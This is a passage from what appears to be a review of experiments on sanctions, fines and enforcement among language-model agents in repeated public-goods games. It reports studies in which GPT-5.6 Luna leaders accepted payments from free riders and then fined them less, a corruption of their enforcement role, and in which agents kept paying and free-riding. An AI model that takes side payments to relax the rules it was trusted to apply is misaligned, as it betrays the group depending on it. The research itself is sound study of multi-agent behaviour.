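
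A designer can make one agent responsible for the team's whole result instead of having it enforce norms. Srinivasan and colleagues made teams safer this way, without any sanctions.

### Leaders who take payments

A leader who sets the fines may also profit from them. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, studied this in 4,320 games with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Five players received 10 points in each of 15 rounds, and one of them, the leader, could fine the others. In some games, players could offer the leader points. The leader could accept an offer and still fine the player who made it.

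If each contributed point returns ρ to every player, the group's total payoff in a round is

50 + (5ρ − 1)C − F

where C is the sum of contributions and F the sum of fines. Payments between players cancel out, but fines destroy points. With ρ = 0.3, a fine of 5 points benefits the group only if it brings in more than 10 points of extra contributions. With ρ = 0.7, more than 2 points are enough.

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders far less if they had offered a payment, whatever the leader's instructions were:

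| Leader's instructions | Average fine for a free rider without an offer | With an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own payoff | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

With ρ = 0.5, a player who contributes everything loses 5 points. Under a selfish leader, a player who free-rides openly loses 7.7 points, so contributing is better. But a free rider who offers 1 point loses only about 2.8, so the sanction no longer deters free-riding. If the other leaders' fines were the same in every version of the game, they were too small to deter it even without an offer, because a player who contributes everything always loses at least 3 points.

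Allowing payments reduced the earnings of Luna groups by 5.5 to 8.4 per cent. The losses were larger, at 8.4 to 20.2 per cent, when everyone's contributions, offers and fines were published. One likely reason is that players could also see from the published record that paying the leader worked.

Claude Haiku 5.5 players rarely offered payments, and leaders were no more lenient toward those who did. But when Baltaji and Varshney added to these groups a scripted player that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point each round, leaders often responded with more fines, which destroyed points without changing the player's behavior. The losses stayed small only when leaders were told to put the group first and the record was private. Removing such a player, as Ye and Steinhardt did with violators, would stop these losses.

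These games also provide some evidence that agents respond to what happens to them. After Luna players made an offer and escaped a fine, they kept paying and free-riding in 75 to 83 per cent of cases. If the leader refused the offer, they contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round. In games with the scripted player, Luna players who were fined despite making an offer raised their contributions by 0.7 to 5.6 points. Some of this increase may be unrelated to the fine, because a player that has contributed nothing cannot contribute less. The study had no games without fines, so it does not show whether fines raised contributions overall.

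### Expecting more punishment than people do

An agent's behaviour can also depend on the sanctions it expects. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of six models with those of 871 people, using 450 short descriptions of everyday norm violations. The people expected family and close friends to do nothing in 22 per cent of cases, acquaintances in 38 per cent and strangers in 60 per cent.

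All six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, predicted too many negative reactions. They were wrong most often where people expected no reaction, and they agreed with people less as the observer became more distant from the violator. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip towards verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

The study tested the models' predictions about people, not the models' own conduct. If models act on such expectations, they may be easier to deter than if they knew the true figures. Suppose a violation is worth 2 and the fine is 5. A 20 per cent chance of detection is too low to deter, but an agent that believes the chance is 50 per cent will comply. People corrected their beliefs after the drunk-driving crackdown that Tyler describes. A language model might take longer to do so, as GPT-5.6 Sol did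 in *NormGym*. The same bias could make a model too harsh when it enforces the norm.

### Why the results differ

Whether sanctions work depends most clearly on the model. In the donor game, three models received the same instructions and the same option to punish, but only one benefited. Sanctions can improve little when agents already contribute nearly everything, as many of Bin Tareaf's did. Qwen Plus contributed nothing by itself, and the groups that did better with a manager were those that included it.

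The prompts also differed in whether they gave players a goal. Vallinder and Hughes, Seyedin and colleagues, and Baltaji and Varshney told players to maximise their own payoffs, which a fine would reduce. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not state this goal, and neither did Teo's neutral prompt. But a stated goal is not enough to make punishment work, because GPT-4o and Gemini had one in the donor game and punishment did not help them.

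Small changes in wording can have larger effects than any of the sanctions. In Bin Tareaf's Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its rate by 99 points, which fits the poor record of reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Comparisons between studies with different prompts are therefore weak evidence about sanctions. Experiments that add or remove only the option to punish are more useful.

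In those comparisons, whether sanctions worked seems to depend on who was punished and whether that agent knew about the penalty. The managers in the mixed groups could see who had contributed too little, and everyone could see whom the managers punished and why. Many of Teo's agents punished the most generous member, who may never have learned that the loss was a punishment. Under the deterrence condition, sanctions would fail there for any kind of agent, because contributing raised the expected penalty.
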